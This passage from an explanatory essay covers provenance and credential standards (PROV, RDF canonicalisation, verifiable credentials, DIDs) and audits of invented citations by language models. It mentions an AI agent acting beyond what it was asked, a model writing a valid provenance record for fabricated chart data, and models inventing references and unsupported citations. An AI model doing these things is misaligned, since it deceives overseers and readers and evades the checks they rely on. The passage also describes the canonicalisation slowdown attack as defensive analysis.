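`actedOnBehalfOf` also doesn't establish that Dana authorised anything. Under W3C's definition of delegation, a PROV agent can assign the authority to itself, and the definition covers an "altruistic initiative" by the one who acts. If the model emailed one of Dana's sources without being asked, because this seemed helpful, the line `actedOnBehalfOf(ex:model, ex:dana)` would still be correct PROV. An overseer can use the vocabulary to describe a delegation chain, but needs other evidence that each person in the chain agreed to it.

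### Bundles

The record above leaves open who wrote it. PROV handles this with a bundle, a named set of statements that is also an entity and can therefore have its own provenance:

```
bundle ex:record1
  ...the statements above...
endBundle

entity(ex:record1, [ prov:type='prov:Bundle' ])
wasAttributedTo(ex:record1, ex:model)
```

Here the model wrote the record of its own work. An overseer would probably want a second bundle from a source the model doesn't control, such as the server that sends it files. If the server's bundle shows no download of the dataset, the model may have made up the numbers in the chart.

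A person comparing the two bundles could notice this, but a standard PROV validator wouldn't detect it, because it checks each bundle separately. Merging the bundles first wouldn't help, since a missing download doesn't contradict the statement that the model used the dataset. The newspaper would have to add its own rule, such as requiring every file in the model's record to appear in the server's.

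### What makes a record valid

Cheney and colleagues define four kinds of constraint:

- Uniqueness constraints prevent conflicting accounts of the same thing. A record that gives two different start times for `ex:plot` is invalid.
- Type constraints work out what each name refers to. In `used(ex:plot, ex:dataset)`, the first must be an activity and the second an entity.
- Impossibility constraints forbid certain combinations. Nothing can be both an entity and an activity, so a developer who swaps the two names in that statement will produce an invalid record.
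- Ordering constraints require a possible sequence of events. The chart can't derive from the answer if the answer derives from the chart.

To check the order, a program draws an arrow from each event to every event that must come after it, and then looks for loops. A loop usually means that something would have had to happen before itself. (Events that may be simultaneous can form a harmless loop.)

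The program ignores clock times when it does this. A record can be valid even if it has Edith publishing the dataset at ten o'clock and the model drawing a chart from it at nine. Computers' clocks often differ, and the designers didn't want to reject honest records for that reason. Software may flag such times as suspicious, but it doesn't have to.

A valid record therefore describes a possible history. Validation catches careless mistakes and some careless lies, but not a consistent fabrication. A language model can easily write a valid PROV record for a chart whose numbers it made up. W3C recommends that software check validity but does not require it.

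### What PROV leaves out

PROV has no signatures. Anyone can write `wasAttributedTo(ex:record1, ex:edith)`, and the standard gives readers no way to confirm that Edith had anything to do with the record. This was a choice about scope, since Gil and colleagues had treated provenance as separate from authentication and trust.

Adding signatures later was awkward because PROV records come in several formats. As Moreau pointed out in *A Canonical Form for PROV Documents* (2017), W3C never defined when records in different formats are equivalent. ProvStore, an online archive of PROV records, accepts a record in one format and can return it in another, which changes the hash and breaks an ordinary signature. Conversion can also change the content. In one of Moreau's examples, two entities swap creation times when a record is converted from PROV-N to RDF and back. Cheney and colleagues had defined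 a fixed form for comparing records, but some invalid records have no such form. Moreau proposed a canonical form for every record, valid or not, because an investigator may well need to prove who wrote a faulty one.

PROV also does not require anyone to record anything. The single statement `entity(ex:chart)` is a valid record. A program may infer from it the obvious fact that something produced the chart at some time.

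PROV also leaves the level of detail open. One developer might write a single line, `wasDerivedFrom(ex:answer, ex:dataset)`, while another writes hundreds that cover every file the model opened. Both records are valid, and there is no rule for converting one into the other. W3C (2013) accepts that people with different perspectives will capture different information, and illustrates this with two records of one of its own drafts. The authors' record covers the editing, while the organisation's covers the requests and policies that an auditor would look for. This flexibility is convenient for record-keepers, but an overseer who wants to compare AI agents from two companies first has to get both to log the same things. Partly for this reason, researchers have proposed extensions of PROV for AI agents since 2025.

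### Who uses PROV

Before W3C would approve PROV, the working group had to show that at least two programs supported each feature. *PROV Implementation Report* (Huynh, Groth and Zednik, 2013) lists 66 entries: 41 applications, frameworks and services, 13 vocabularies that extend PROV, 9 datasets or vocabularies that use it, and 3 validators. Of the 41 programs, 39 handled entities, but only 15 handled delegation, the feature most relevant to AI agents' authority, and only 8 handled quotation, the feature most relevant to citations. Only three programs read records that another program had made, and two of these were validators. The entries came from developers, many of them in universities, who answered the group's surveys, so the list shows that people could build PROV software but gives little evidence of how many people used it.

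PROV did best in scientific workflow systems, where it began. Two of these systems, Apache Taverna and VisTrails, generate PROV records, according to Dublin Core, a body that maintains metadata vocabularies. In such a system a central program records the provenance, so scientists get the record with almost no extra effort, and they are often the first to need it. Other early users include the 2014 US National Climate Assessment, which used provenance to link its conclusions to the underlying research, and The Gazette, the British government's journal of legal notices, which devised its own way of signing its records.

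FHIR, the main modern standard for exchanging health records, also has a Provenance record based on PROV, with fields for who acted and on whose behalf. FHIR added an optional field for a digital signature. A 2020 US rule requires certified health-record software to support two pieces of provenance, the author's organisation and the time of writing. This is far less than PROV can express, but laws rarely require software to support any of it.

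RO-Crate, a format for packaging research data with its description, mainly uses terms from schema.org rather than PROV to describe how a file came about. Its designers chose schema.org, a vocabulary made for web pages that web developers already knew, and also provide a mapping to PROV.

PROV is almost absent from ordinary web pages. Moreau and colleagues cite a survey in which about 35% of linked datasets exposed some provenance, but that figure covers every provenance vocabulary, and linked datasets are a tiny part of the web. The major browsers and search engines don't use PROV statements. The panda scenario would have needed thousands of blogs and news sites to publish records for the benefit of a site that copied from them, which they had no reason to do.

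### Why schema.org and Croissant spread

Some linked data did reach ordinary web pages. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched schema.org in June 2011 as a shared vocabulary for describing what is on a page, such as recipes, products and fact-checks. In 2015, about 31% of a sample of ten billion pages carried schema.org markup, up from 22% a year earlier. By 2024, more than 45 million domains used it.

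Search visibility is the obvious explanation. A recipe site that marks up its ratings and cooking times may get stars and a photograph in Google's results, which attract clicks. Site owners had joined ICRA's directory for a similar reason, to get a link. The incentive also helps explain which terms sites use. Product prices and review scores are common because search engines display them. Schema.org has a provenance term, `isBasedOn`, which names the work that something came from, but using it doesn't visibly change how a page appears in ordinary search results.

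Visibility alone can't explain adoption. Yahoo began rewarding structured data in 2008 and Google in 2009, but relatively few sites responded while they had to choose between several competing vocabularies. Agreement on a single vocabulary and automation also seem to have mattered. Publishing tools and online shop software began to add the markup by default, so many site owners now have it without having decided to.

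Croissant fits the visibility explanation less well. The industry group MLCommons released it in March 2024 as a format, built on schema.org, for describing machine-learning datasets. A Croissant file lists a dataset's creator, licence, files and columns, and can include a hash of each file. Hundreds of thousands of datasets soon had one, mainly because the repositories Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML generate the files automatically. Google's search engine for datasets reads them, which helps publishers a little. Developers benefit more directly, because common machine-learning tools can load a dataset from its Croissant file. In 2025 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring the format for new datasets submitted to its datasets track.

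If search engines rewarded provenance statements, many more sites would probably publish them, but it would be hard to ensure that the statements were true. Google can withdraw the stars from a site whose markup doesn't match what visitors see on the page. To test a statement that a chart derives from a certain dataset, Google would need to obtain the right version of the dataset and redraw the chart.

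## Signed linked data and verifiable credentials, from 2014

PROV doesn't provide signatures, but the newspaper with the burglary chart could sign the file that holds its record. An ordinary hash is enough for a file that doesn't change in transit, according to an explainer from W3C's *RDF Dataset Canonicalization and Hash Working Group*, and Carroll had reached much the same view by 2009.

Databases often split linked data into separate statements, add statements from elsewhere, and later write them all out in a different order. The original statements still mean the same thing, but a signature made on the original file no longer matches. W3C's Credentials Community Group, founded in 2014, wanted signatures that would stay valid after this processing, for use on diplomas, licences and similar documents.

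### Why a plain hash fails

If everything in the data had a web address, sorting the lines would do most of what a signer needs to get the same text each time. But RDF also lets a writer describe things without an address, such as by stating that somebody wrote a report without naming that person. The program that saves the data gives this unnamed node a temporary label beginning with `_:`, and the next program may choose a different label, so the sorted text may not match.

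Here is an example from *RDF Dataset Canonicalization* (Longley, 2024), as two programs might write it. The letters are arbitrary, but here `:p` is a report, `:u` is an institute, and the relations `:q`, `:r`, `:s` and `:t` mean "was written by", "was checked by", "works for" and "advises".

```
First program            Second program

:p    :q  _:e0 .         :p   :r  _:x .
_:e0  :s  :u .           _:x  :t  :u .
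:p    :r  _:e1 .         :p   :q  _:y .
_:e1  :t  :u .           _:y  :s  :u .
```

Both versions mean that an employee of the institute wrote the report and an adviser checked it. Their hashes differ, and would still differ after sorting, because the labels differ.

Longley's algorithm gives every unnamed node a label that depends only on the statements around it. It had versions in 2012 and 2015, and W3C standardized it as RDFC-1.0 in May 2024.

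1. The program collects the statements that mention each unnamed node. For `_:e0`, these are the first two lines.
2. In a copy of those lines, it writes `_:a` for the node itself and `_:z` for any other unnamed node. It then sorts the lines and hashes them. The hash for `_:e0` begins 21d1dd5b and the hash for `_:e1` begins 6fa0b9bd.
3. It hands out final labels, in order of hash, to the nodes that share their hash with no other node. Here `_:e0` becomes `_:c14n0` and `_:e1` becomes `_:c14n1`.
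4. If several nodes have the same hash, it searches further into the graph to tell them apart.
5. It writes out all the statements with their final labels, in a fixed layout and in sorted order.

For the second program's version, step 2 turns the lines about `_:y` into the same text as the lines about `_:e0`. The same text produces the same hash, and therefore the same label and final output. The signer hashes and signs that output.

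### The worst case

Step 4 matters when unnamed nodes look alike. Longley's "double circle" has two of them:

```
_:e0  :next  _:e1 .
_:e0  :prev  _:e1 .
_:e1  :next  _:e0 .
_:e1  :prev  _:e0 .
```

The nodes `_:e0` and `_:e1` link to each other in the same way, so both get the same hash, beginning 60dc8fc7. To try to distinguish them, the program starts at `_:e0`, follows the links to `_:e1`, and hashes a description of the route. It then does the same from `_:e1`. The two descriptions match, so the nodes are interchangeable and the final text will be the same whichever comes first.

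When a node has several neighbours that look alike, the program tries every order of visiting them and keeps the shortest description. If eight unnamed people all know each other, each has seven such neighbours, which gives 7! = 5,040 orders from each of eight starting points, or 40,320 in total.

Fujie and Suzuki (2026), in *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines*, timed such cases with a widely used JavaScript library. On their main test machine, a simple credential took 0.049 milliseconds to canonicalise. Five unnamed nodes that all linked to each other took 13.6 milliseconds, and each further node multiplied the time by about ten. Eight nodes, in a file of 1,196 bytes, took 13.5 seconds.

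An attacker doesn't need a key to exploit this, because a checking program has to canonicalise the data before it can test the signature. Counting unnamed nodes is a poor defence, because in the same tests the file with eight of them took far longer than a file with 1,500 but no loops. Longley requires programs to give up on such input, but the library version that Fujie and Suzuki tested had no limit by default, though later versions have one. The released Python and Go libraries they inspected offered no limit.

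Hogan's *Canonical Forms for Isomorphic and Equivalent RDF* reports that hard cases were rare among 9.9 million real graphs, and a typical education credential takes about 1.6 milliseconds to process. The worst case is a real danger to a public website that accepts credentials from strangers. An overseer who reads records from a few known companies can avoid most of this danger by setting a limit and rejecting unknown senders first.

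### The parts of a verifiable credential

The main product of this work is the verifiable credential. W3C published the first version of its data model in 2019 and version 2.0 in May 2025. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (2026) gives the example of a university that issues a degree certificate, a graduate who holds it, and an employer whose software verifies it.

Ruiz's visit to the library's website, an example from Berners-Lee's plan for the Semantic Web, works the same way. The university issues this credential, the wallet app on Ruiz's phone stores it, and the library checks it. In this credential, words replace the web addresses.

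```
{
  "@context": ["address of W3C's terms",
               "address of the university's terms"],
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "MembershipCredential"],
  "issuer": "did:web:university.example",
  "validFrom": "2026-09-01T00:00:00Z",
  "validUntil": "2027-08-31T23:59:59Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:example:ruiz",
    "role": "member",
    "birthdate": "1990-01-01"
  },
  "credentialStatus": {
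    "type": "BitstringStatusListEntry",
    "statusPurpose": "revocation",
    "statusListIndex": "70412",
    "statusListCredential": "address of the list"
  },
  "proof": {
    "type": "DataIntegrityProof",
    "cryptosuite": "eddsa-rdfc-2022",
    "verificationMethod": "did:web:university.example#key-1",
    "proofPurpose": "assertionMethod",
    "proofValue": "z58DAdFf..."
  }
}
```

Every credential needs a context, a type, an issuer and a subject. The dates and the status entry are optional. The `proof` block holds the signature and specifies which key and method the library's software should use.

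An issuer can add other fields. Blockcerts' *VC v2 compliance report*, a software project's checklist for version 2.0, includes `termsOfUse`, `credentialSchema` (which describes the expected layout) and `evidence`. The university could use `evidence` to record that a clerk had looked at Ruiz's passport.

Anyone who copied the file could pose as Ruiz, so the library sends a random number, and Ruiz's wallet signs it with the private key that belongs to `did:example:ruiz`. The library's software then checks both signatures, the dates and the status. It doesn't have to contact the university about Ruiz, so the university doesn't learn what its members read. A draft of W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023) leaves the verifier to decide, by its own rules, whether to rely on the claims.

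### Status lists

The university publishes a signed list of at least 131,072 bits, one for each credential. To revoke Ruiz's membership, it sets bit 70,412 to 1. The list takes up 16 kilobytes at the minimum length and compresses to much less if few bits are set. The library downloads the whole list, so the university can see that somebody checked a credential but can't tell whose.

Like the older lists of revoked certificates, a status list is only as current as the verifier's last download. It also shows only a credential's present status, while an investigator usually needs to know its past status. Fujie and Suzuki cite a survey by Brunner and colleagues that found no standard way to prove when an issuer revoked a credential. Suppose an AI agent used a credential in January and an overseer examines the case in March. The March list shows that the credential is now invalid, but not whether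 it was valid in January. To establish that, whoever relied on the credential would have to have saved a dated copy of the list in January.

### Hiding some of the claims

The library has no reason to see Ruiz's date of birth. But if the wallet simply deleted that line, the university's signature would fail.

SD-JWT solves this with hashes. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it in 2025. For each claim that the holder may want to hide, the issuer writes a short piece of text with a random value, the claim's name and its content:

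```
["random value", "birthdate", "1990-01-01"]
```

The issuer puts only the hash of this text into the signed credential and gives the text to the holder separately. Ruiz's wallet can show the credential with or without the text. If a bar needs the birthdate, the wallet sends the text, and the bar's software hashes it and checks that the hash is in the signed credential.

The random value prevents guessing. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so without that value a librarian could hash them all in less than a second and see which one matched.

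SD-JWT hides the claims but doesn't prevent tracking. The hashes and the signature are the same each time Ruiz shows the credential, so the library and the bar can compare records and discover that they served the same person. An issuer can prevent this by supplying a batch of single-use credentials. The BBS signature scheme instead lets the wallet derive a new proof for each use, and two verifiers can't link these proofs. In November 2026, W3C's specification for BBS was still a draft.

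### What plain JSON signatures leave out

W3C supports two ways to sign a credential because, as van der Hiel's W3C announcement of version 2.0 explains, users have different technical and regulatory requirements. The signature can sit inside the credential, as in Ruiz's example, or wrap around it. The first kind uses W3C's Data Integrity standard. The second uses JOSE and COSE, the IETF's general-purpose formats for signing JSON and its binary equivalent, CBOR.

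Two other formats compete with W3C's data model as a whole. SD-JWT VC is an IETF draft that builds on SD-JWT, and mdoc is an ISO standard for identity documents on phones.

| Method | What the issuer signs | Can the holder hide claims? | What if someone replaces the context file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Integrity with RDFC-1.0 | The canonical statements | Only with special variants | The signature fails |
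| Data Integrity with JCS, which puts JSON into a fixed layout | The JSON text | No | The signature still passes |
| JOSE or COSE around a W3C credential | The exact bytes | Only in combination with SD-JWT | The signature still passes |
| SD-JWT VC | The exact bytes, including hashes of hidden claims | Yes | It has no context file |
| mdoc | The exact bytes, including hashes of hidden claims | Yes | It has no context file |

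The last column shows the main argument for canonicalising RDF. Suppose a signed record contains `"reviewer": "Ruiz"`, and the context file defines "reviewer" as someone who checked the spelling. Someone later gains control of the file's address and redefines the word to mean someone who accepts legal responsibility. With RDFC-1.0, the checking program uses the new definition, arrives at a different statement and rejects the signature. If the signer signed plain JSON, the signature covers the context file's address but not its contents, so it still passes and Ruiz appears to have accepted legal responsibility for the report. The reasoning is straightforward, but Fujie and Suzuki derive it from the specifications and have not yet demonstrated a working attack.

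Verifiers can remedy this by keeping their own copies of the context files they accept. This makes sense with RDFC-1.0 too, because a program that fetches contexts will request any address listed in the credential. In one test, such a program tried to reach an internal address where cloud servers keep configuration data.

SD-JWT VC and mdoc leave out the context file, so nobody can replace it. Each credential names its type, and programmers read the documentation for that type to learn what "reviewer" means. This is adequate for an airport scanner that accepts two kinds of document, but less suitable for an overseer who wants to combine provenance records from a dozen AI companies, because somebody has to match up the terms by hand before a program can join the companies' statements. Converting a record to another format also breaks the signature, which was Moreau's complaint about PROV records.

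Speed is a poor reason to choose between these credential formats. In Fujie and Suzuki's *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats* (2026), issuing, showing and checking a credential took 0.27 milliseconds for mdoc, 0.30 for SD-JWT VC and 0.53 for W3C's format with RDFC-1.0. Canonicalisation accounts for most of the difference, which is too small for anyone at a library or an airport to notice. Simplicity probably matters more to developers, many of whom already use the IETF's formats to log people in.

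### Decentralised identifiers

In the example, the university appears as `did:web:university.example`, which is a decentralised identifier (DID). A DID leads to its owner's public keys and need not come from a central registry. Its first part is always `did`, the second names a method, and the third identifies the owner within that method. The method defines how a program finds the DID document, which lists the keys. According to Redmondmag's *Decentralized Identifiers Finalized as W3C Recommendation* (2022), the designers would ideally like software under the owner's control, such as a wallet, to create that document.

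The methods have little in common. With `did:web`, the program downloads the document from the owner's website, so it relies on the domain name system and ordinary web certificates. With `did:key`, the identifier is a public key, so the program doesn't need to look anything up, but the owner can never change the key. Many other methods store the document on a blockchain.

A DID by itself doesn't identify its owner, and Brunner and colleagues point out that the standard leaves this identification to others. They also found no way for an owner to recover after losing the private key.

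In September 2021 the DID specification went to W3C's members for a vote. Sporny, one of its editors, counted 40 member companies in favour, while Google, Apple and Mozilla lodged formal objections. *DID promises to give web users more control over their digital identities*, from PortSwigger, quotes Google's argument that the standard is useful only with methods, "which need their own specifications". Google didn't think anyone could review the standard without the methods. Mozilla argued that a registry of more than 50 methods would lead to divergence, and objected to how much energy methods consumed if they used blockchains like Bitcoin's.

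Supporters were angry. Reed, of the identity company Evernym, was "stunned" at how much the objections reflected misunderstandings. In Biometric Update's *Decentralized identifiers 1.0 are now a W3C standard*, a supporter calls the objections an abuse of process because the three companies had not raised them within the working group. This is a little unfair to Mozilla, which had clearly objected, though not formally, when W3C proposed the group in 2019, according to an email about W3C's *Report for the DiD Formal Objections*. Apple had abstained and Google hadn't replied. Sporny also complained that W3C's new procedure would let the objectors sit on the council that judged their objections.

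After hearing from the objectors, the working group and W3C's technical advisers, W3C's Director overruled the objections in *Disposition of comments and Director's decision on DiD 1.0*, and DIDs became a standard in July 2022. But the Director conceded part of Google's point by asking the group to standardise some methods next and show that they work together.

Google and Mozilla had a good case, because by mid-2022 there were more than 100 experimental methods, and supporting one doesn't let a program read the others. In April 2026, a W3C (2026) mailing list carried a proposal for another, `did:pki`, which would connect DIDs to national certificate systems. But the choice of method matters less if a verifier deals with only a few issuers, since it can support the methods they use.

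### Deployments

The COVID-19 pandemic produced the largest trials of signed personal credentials. EU member states issued more than 2.3 billion COVID certificates between 2021 and 2023. Each was a QR code with a COSE signature that an app could check offline. India, which gave more than two billion vaccine doses, issued its certificates in an early version of W3C's format. People had a strong reason to carry a certificate, because they might need one to board a plane or enter a restaurant. When governments dropped those requirements, the certificates largely fell out of use.

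Mobile driving licences use mdoc, a format designed for face-to-face checks. The phone sends the licence to a reader over a short-range radio link, and neither device needs an internet connection. In November 2025 Apple reported that twelve US states and Puerto Rico let residents store a licence in its wallet. It also said a new digital ID based on the US passport would work at more than 250 US airports.

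The most ambitious project is the European digital identity wallet, an app that will hold identity cards, driving licences and education records. EU law requires every member state to offer one by 24 December 2026. By mid-September only three of the 27 had done so, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), published on 2 December, a senior Latvian official says practically no country will meet the deadline. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements, and Latvia had not finished its procurement.

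The wallet could still succeed despite this delay. It is optional for residents, who may ignore it, but banks and several other kinds of business will have to accept it from late 2027. No similar rule ever required businesses to accept PICS or P3P.

EU wallets must support two credential formats, SD-JWT VC and mdoc. In 2024, a speaker at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, still thought European identity cards would probably be based on W3C's credentials. Linked-data signatures have done better in education, where Open Badges 3.0, a common format for certificates of achievement, builds on W3C's data model.

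Several schemes have closed, and most of them depended on blockchains:

- Germany released an app called ID Wallet in September 2021, with a digital driving licence. It withdrew the app within a week, after the servers failed under the load and researchers criticised its security.
- Microsoft helped to build ION, a DID method on top of Bitcoin, and removed it from its own credential service in 2023.
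- TBD, a subsidiary of the payments company Block, developed wallets and DID software until Block closed it in late 2024.
- The Sovrin Foundation, which had run a public ledger for DIDs since 2017, announced that it would shut the ledger down by the end of March 2025.

Storing an issuer's keys on a ledger doesn't make anyone ask for the issuer's credentials. The COVID certificates had billions of users without a blockchain because governments had already told airlines and restaurants to check them.

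### Who decides which issuers count?

A diploma mill can issue a verifiable credential with a valid signature, a DID that resolves to the mill's keys, and an up-to-date status list. Checking these won't reveal that the mill is a fraud, so an employer has to learn that from another source. In the PortSwigger article, a critic named Wilson says that decentralised identifiers change little here, since "external authorities" still administer the credentials.

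Defenders answer with trust registries, which are published lists of the issuers some authority recognises and the kinds of credential each may issue. A ministry of education could list its country's universities, and an employer's software would accept a degree only from an issuer on that list.

These lists can be more precise than the browser trust lists that included DigiNotar. A university on the ministry's list could issue degrees but not driving licences, so an intruder who broke into its systems could do less damage.

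The EU's COVID certificates had a registry of this kind. Each country uploaded its health authorities' public keys to a central gateway, and the apps that checked certificates downloaded them. In October 2021, certificates in the name of Adolf Hitler appeared online and passed as valid, apparently because someone had gained access to software that issued real ones. The registry's list of issuers was accurate. Deleting the key used to sign the forgeries would also have invalidated every genuine certificate signed with it.

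Switzerland, whose voters narrowly approved a state electronic identity in September 2025, uses two registries to separate information that a single list tends to blur. Any organisation can put its keys in the base registry, while the second shows which organisations the government has identified. W3C's community is also working on "Verifiable Credentials for Recognition", apparently to let one organisation sign a statement that it recognises another. Several organisations, including the Dutch research institute TNO, had made formal commitments to version 0.9 by April 2026.

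A registry works well if people already agree on who is in charge. The law determines who may issue a driving licence, so the registry only has to list those issuers. People do not agree on who counts as a journalist or a competent evaluator of AI models. Two bodies could publish conflicting lists, and the verifier would still have to decide which one to trust.

The problem is smaller for an AI agent's authority, because a company can let an agent spend the company's money without a ministry confirming it. A shop only needs to know that the key belongs to the company and that the person who used it had the right to do so.

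## Sources for claims and citations by AI, 2015 to 2026

A signed degree certificate shows an employer who vouches for the graduate. But when someone reads that two drugs are dangerous together, the evidence usually matters more than who signed the statement. Scientists, Wikidata's volunteers and fact-checkers have each developed a way to attach such evidence to a claim so that a program can find it.

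### Nanopublications

A nanopublication is a small package of linked data that contains one claim and its history. *Provenance-Centered Dataset of Drug-Drug Interactions* (2015) applies the format to medicines. Here is a simplified example with made-up names:

```
assertion {
  ex:aspirin  ex:interactsWith  ex:warfarin .
}
provenance {
  ex:assertion  prov:wasDerivedFrom  ex:drugDatabase .
}
publication information {
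  ex:nanopub  dcterms:creator  ex:ruiz .
  ex:nanopub  dcterms:created  "2026-03-03" .
}
```

The provenance part records how the claim came about, while the publication information records who made the package and when. Separating them makes sense because Ruiz may have copied the claim from a database without being involved in the research.

Most nanopublications have a Trusty URI, an address that includes a hash of the content. An example in *Knowledge Graphs Evolution and Preservation* (2020) ends like this:

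```
r1.RAcbjcRIQozo2wBMq4WcCYkFAjRz0AX-Ux3PquZZrC68s
```

In a nanopublication's address, the letters RA identify the method, and the 43 characters after them encode the hash. A program that downloads the nanopublication recomputes the hash and compares it with the address, so users don't have to trust the server that supplied the file. The method gives every unnamed node an address before hashing, which avoids the labelling problem that Longley's algorithm solves. Because a nanopublication contains its own address, the program replaces the hash with a blank when calculating it.

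If Ruiz corrects a typing error, the hash changes and the new version needs a new address. The old version stays on the servers, and *nanopub-java* (2015) warns users that they cannot undo a publication. A citation to a Trusty URI therefore points to one exact text, and a language model that made up such an address could not produce content to match it. But anybody can publish on the server network described in *Nanopublications* (2018), so a matching hash is no evidence that the claim is true.

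That network had fifteen servers in nine countries in 2018. More than ten million nanopublications existed by then, mostly in the life sciences, where programs had generated them from existing databases. Supporters hoped nanopublications would replace articles as the main form of research output. *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (2022) reports a field study that tried them for papers and reviews. Scientists still write articles, probably because reducing a finding to a few RDF statements is extra work and loses most of its qualifications.

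### Wikidata references

Wikidata's guidelines, which *WDV* (2022) quotes, call the database "a secondary knowledge base" that links to references. An editor who enters a city's population can attach the name of the census, the address of the web page and the date of retrieval.

This is by far the most widespread of the three methods. Wikidata held about 1.15 billion statements in December 2020, according to *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021). *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) found that 77% of Wikidata's claims had at least one reference, and that most of the references led to sources outside Wikipedia and its sister projects. Volunteers add most of these references with programs that import whole databases and attach the source to every statement.

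A Wikidata reference has no hash or signature, so nobody can tell from it whether the page has changed since the editor read it.

### ClaimReview and Google's withdrawal

ClaimReview is a schema.org format that fact-checkers add to their articles. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
{
  "@type": "ClaimReview",
  "claimReviewed": "Burglary in the city has doubled since 2020",
  "author": "Example Fact-Checkers",
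  "reviewRating": { "alternateName": "False" },
  "url": "address of the article"
}
```

A small group that included Glenn Kessler of The Washington Post developed ClaimReview, a markup for fact-checks, in 2015. Google used it to highlight fact-checks in its search results. According to Poynter (2025), fact-checkers tagged more than 250,000 articles, and Google estimated in 2019 that people saw the results about 4 billion times a year. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* cites a figure of over 120 million views in the EU during six months of 2024.

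On 12 June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would stop showing ClaimReview and six other kinds of markup in search results. It said that sites didn't commonly use them and that the displays no longer gave users significant extra value. Clara Jiménez Cruz of the Spanish fact-checker Maldita complained that Google had neither warned nor consulted the people who had supplied the fact-checks for free. A Google spokesperson told Poynter that the change was a "minor cleanup" and that tests had shown no effect on traffic to the pages.

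If the spokesperson is right about traffic, the fact-checkers lost few visitors. But the display had also let people see the verdict without clicking. In a small survey for *Google Search is vandalising the internet*, the British charity Full Fact looked up its own recent fact-checks. In 10–15% of searches, Google's text suggested that Full Fact had reached the opposite conclusion. There is no comparable figure from before the change, so some of these misleading results may predate it.

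Google's display had been the most visible reward for adding ClaimReview. Other search engines can still use the markup, and some fact-checkers feed it to chatbots. Bill Adair of Duke University urges fact-checkers to keep adding it in the hope that it will inform AI search results, and Full Fact still adds it. The markup takes little work to maintain once a publishing tool generates it, so established fact-checkers may well continue. But a new site has little reason to start until an AI company promises to use it.

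### Invented references in published papers

The writers who used these formats usually worked from a source, but a language model can write a citation without one. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned from Google Scholar in early 2026 that a dental journal had cited him. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that he didn't recognise the reference, whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

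Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for invented references among 111 million citations in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. A small share of titles had no match even in papers older than ChatGPT, because software misreads references and databases have gaps. The researchers treated that share as normal and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central (biomedical papers), 0.39% on arXiv (preprints) and 1.91% on SSRN (social science working papers). They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

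Most of the affected papers contain a few invented references among many real ones, as one would expect if authors paste in AI suggestions without checking them all. Journals seldom catch the invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints to publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues used a stricter method for a letter in The Lancet. Their system checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central's open-access papers, using AI to rule out formatting differences, and identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven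 weeks of 2026. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit.

Both audits found that the number of invented references rose sharply from mid-2024, but their figures differ. For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found in more than three years. Topaz's team counted only references it could individually classify as fabricated, so it probably missed many. The excess Zhao and colleagues measured could include ordinary errors that became more common for some other reason. The true number is probably between the two.

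Invented references also appear in computer science papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with invented references at three series of language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent event. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counts 3 confirmed invented references in 2025 and 17 in 2026 at SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education.

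A program can detect most invented references by looking them up, but this may get harder. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of non-existent works have entries in Google Scholar, because other papers have cited them.

### Links that fail

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested 53,090 links from ten AI systems that search the web. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the links did not work. The pages for 3–13% of all links probably never existed, because the links did not work and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no saved copy.

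A web archive can help distinguish dead links from invented ones. About 10% of the links from OpenAI's deep research tool failed, but roughly two-thirds of these had once led to real pages, so the tool had probably found them in an outdated index. None of the failed links from four of OpenAI's simpler search models had an archived copy, which suggests that the models made up the addresses. The method isn't exact, because a real page that the archive never saved will look invented.

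Broken links are the easiest of these errors to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their own links, the share of broken links in the models' answers fell below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged.

### Real sources that don't support the sentence

A working link is weak evidence that the cited page supports the sentence. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports in answer to 130 questions. A program downloaded the page cited for each sentence, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the sentences. These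 companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

More searching made the results worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. Part of the decline could also come from the measurement, because the program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the model didn't mean to cite. If models write longer passages after more searches, they will fail more often under this rule.

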